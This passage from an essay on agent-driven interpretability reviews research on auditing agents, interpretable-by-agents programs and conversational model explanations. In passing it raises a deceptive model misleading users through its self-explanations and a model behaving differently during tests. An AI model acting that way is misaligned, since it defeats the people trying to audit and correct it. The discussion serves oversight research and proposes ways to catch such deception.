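Barez's research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), proposes an agent that chooses among specialised methods, such as patching, steering and weight editing, because no single method suits every problem. He contrasts this agent with verbalisers such as activation oracles, which improve mainly through more training data. He worries that a system trained only to answer accurately could produce explanations that sound right but do not help anyone notice a mistake. He would still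 use verbalisers as components, so his proposal combines tools and agents.

Agents may also need different tools from people. In *Agentic-imodels*, Chandan Singh, Yan Shuo Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repeatedly rewrite small programs that predict a number from a table of data. After each rewrite, they measured how accurately the program predicted and how often GPT-4o could answer questions about it from a printed description alone, such as what it would predict for a given input, or which input would produce a given output. GPT-4o answered 17% of the questions correctly for the most accurate standard method, and 71% for one of the new programs, which predicted almost as well.

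Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new programs to four data-analysis agents. On a benchmark of 13 datasets, the agents scored between 8% and 73% higher than with standard tools. GPT-4o graded the analyses, so bias in the grader could account for part of the gain. The programs analyse tables, so the result may not carry over to neurons and circuits. But the cost is encouraging, since Singh and colleagues estimate that repeating the Claude Code experiments would take three months of a $100 subscription. If agents can rebuild tools that cheaply whenever a better model appears, it matters much less that tools go out of date.

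### Whose understanding counts

Singh and colleagues wanted tools that agents could read, so they replaced the human participants of earlier interpretability research with a language model. This removes a slow step but changes the goal, because agents could come to understand a network while people understood it no better than before.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, prioritize human understanding. Despite the similar name, their method differs from the interpretability agents described earlier because the model under study acts as a teacher. Over a long conversation, it infers what the user knows and adapts its explanations to help the user build a better mental model of how it works. Kim and colleagues value this understanding for its own sake, because people may otherwise fall further behind as models improve.

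They accept that conversation is a poor way to reach a complete explanation, and that a deceptive model could mislead the user. They think methods that look inside the network may be more suitable for high-stakes work. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers ablating or amplifying parts of a model while it explains the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see. This remains a proposal, and it would be hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, so two users would have different conversations and might learn different things.

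Barez's more practical standard is whether an explanation helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. In his example, a medical model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common in the patient's age group. A doctor who knows the patient belongs to a group where the assumption fails can reject the diagnosis without seeing a neuron label. The standard works less well for flaws outside the expert's field. A doctor would have no particular advantage in spotting a model that behaves differently during tests.

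For some jobs, people hardly need to understand the network. When Astra edited Qwen's weights, people could confirm that the looping had decreased by running Qwen. No simple check shows whether a model is hiding something, so people have to rely on an explanation. They cannot read everything the agents produce. At five seconds per label, one person would need more than ten working weeks to read the labels for GPT-2 XL alone. People will therefore need summaries, which can leave out important details.

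If people must understand the result, the time they need to learn it limits the overall gain in speed, by Amdahl's law, because automation has not yet made that step faster. Researchers could measure both this time and the benefit of the explanation by planting faults in a model, then giving one group of experts an agent's explanation and another group only the model's answers. They would record how many faults each group found and how long it took.
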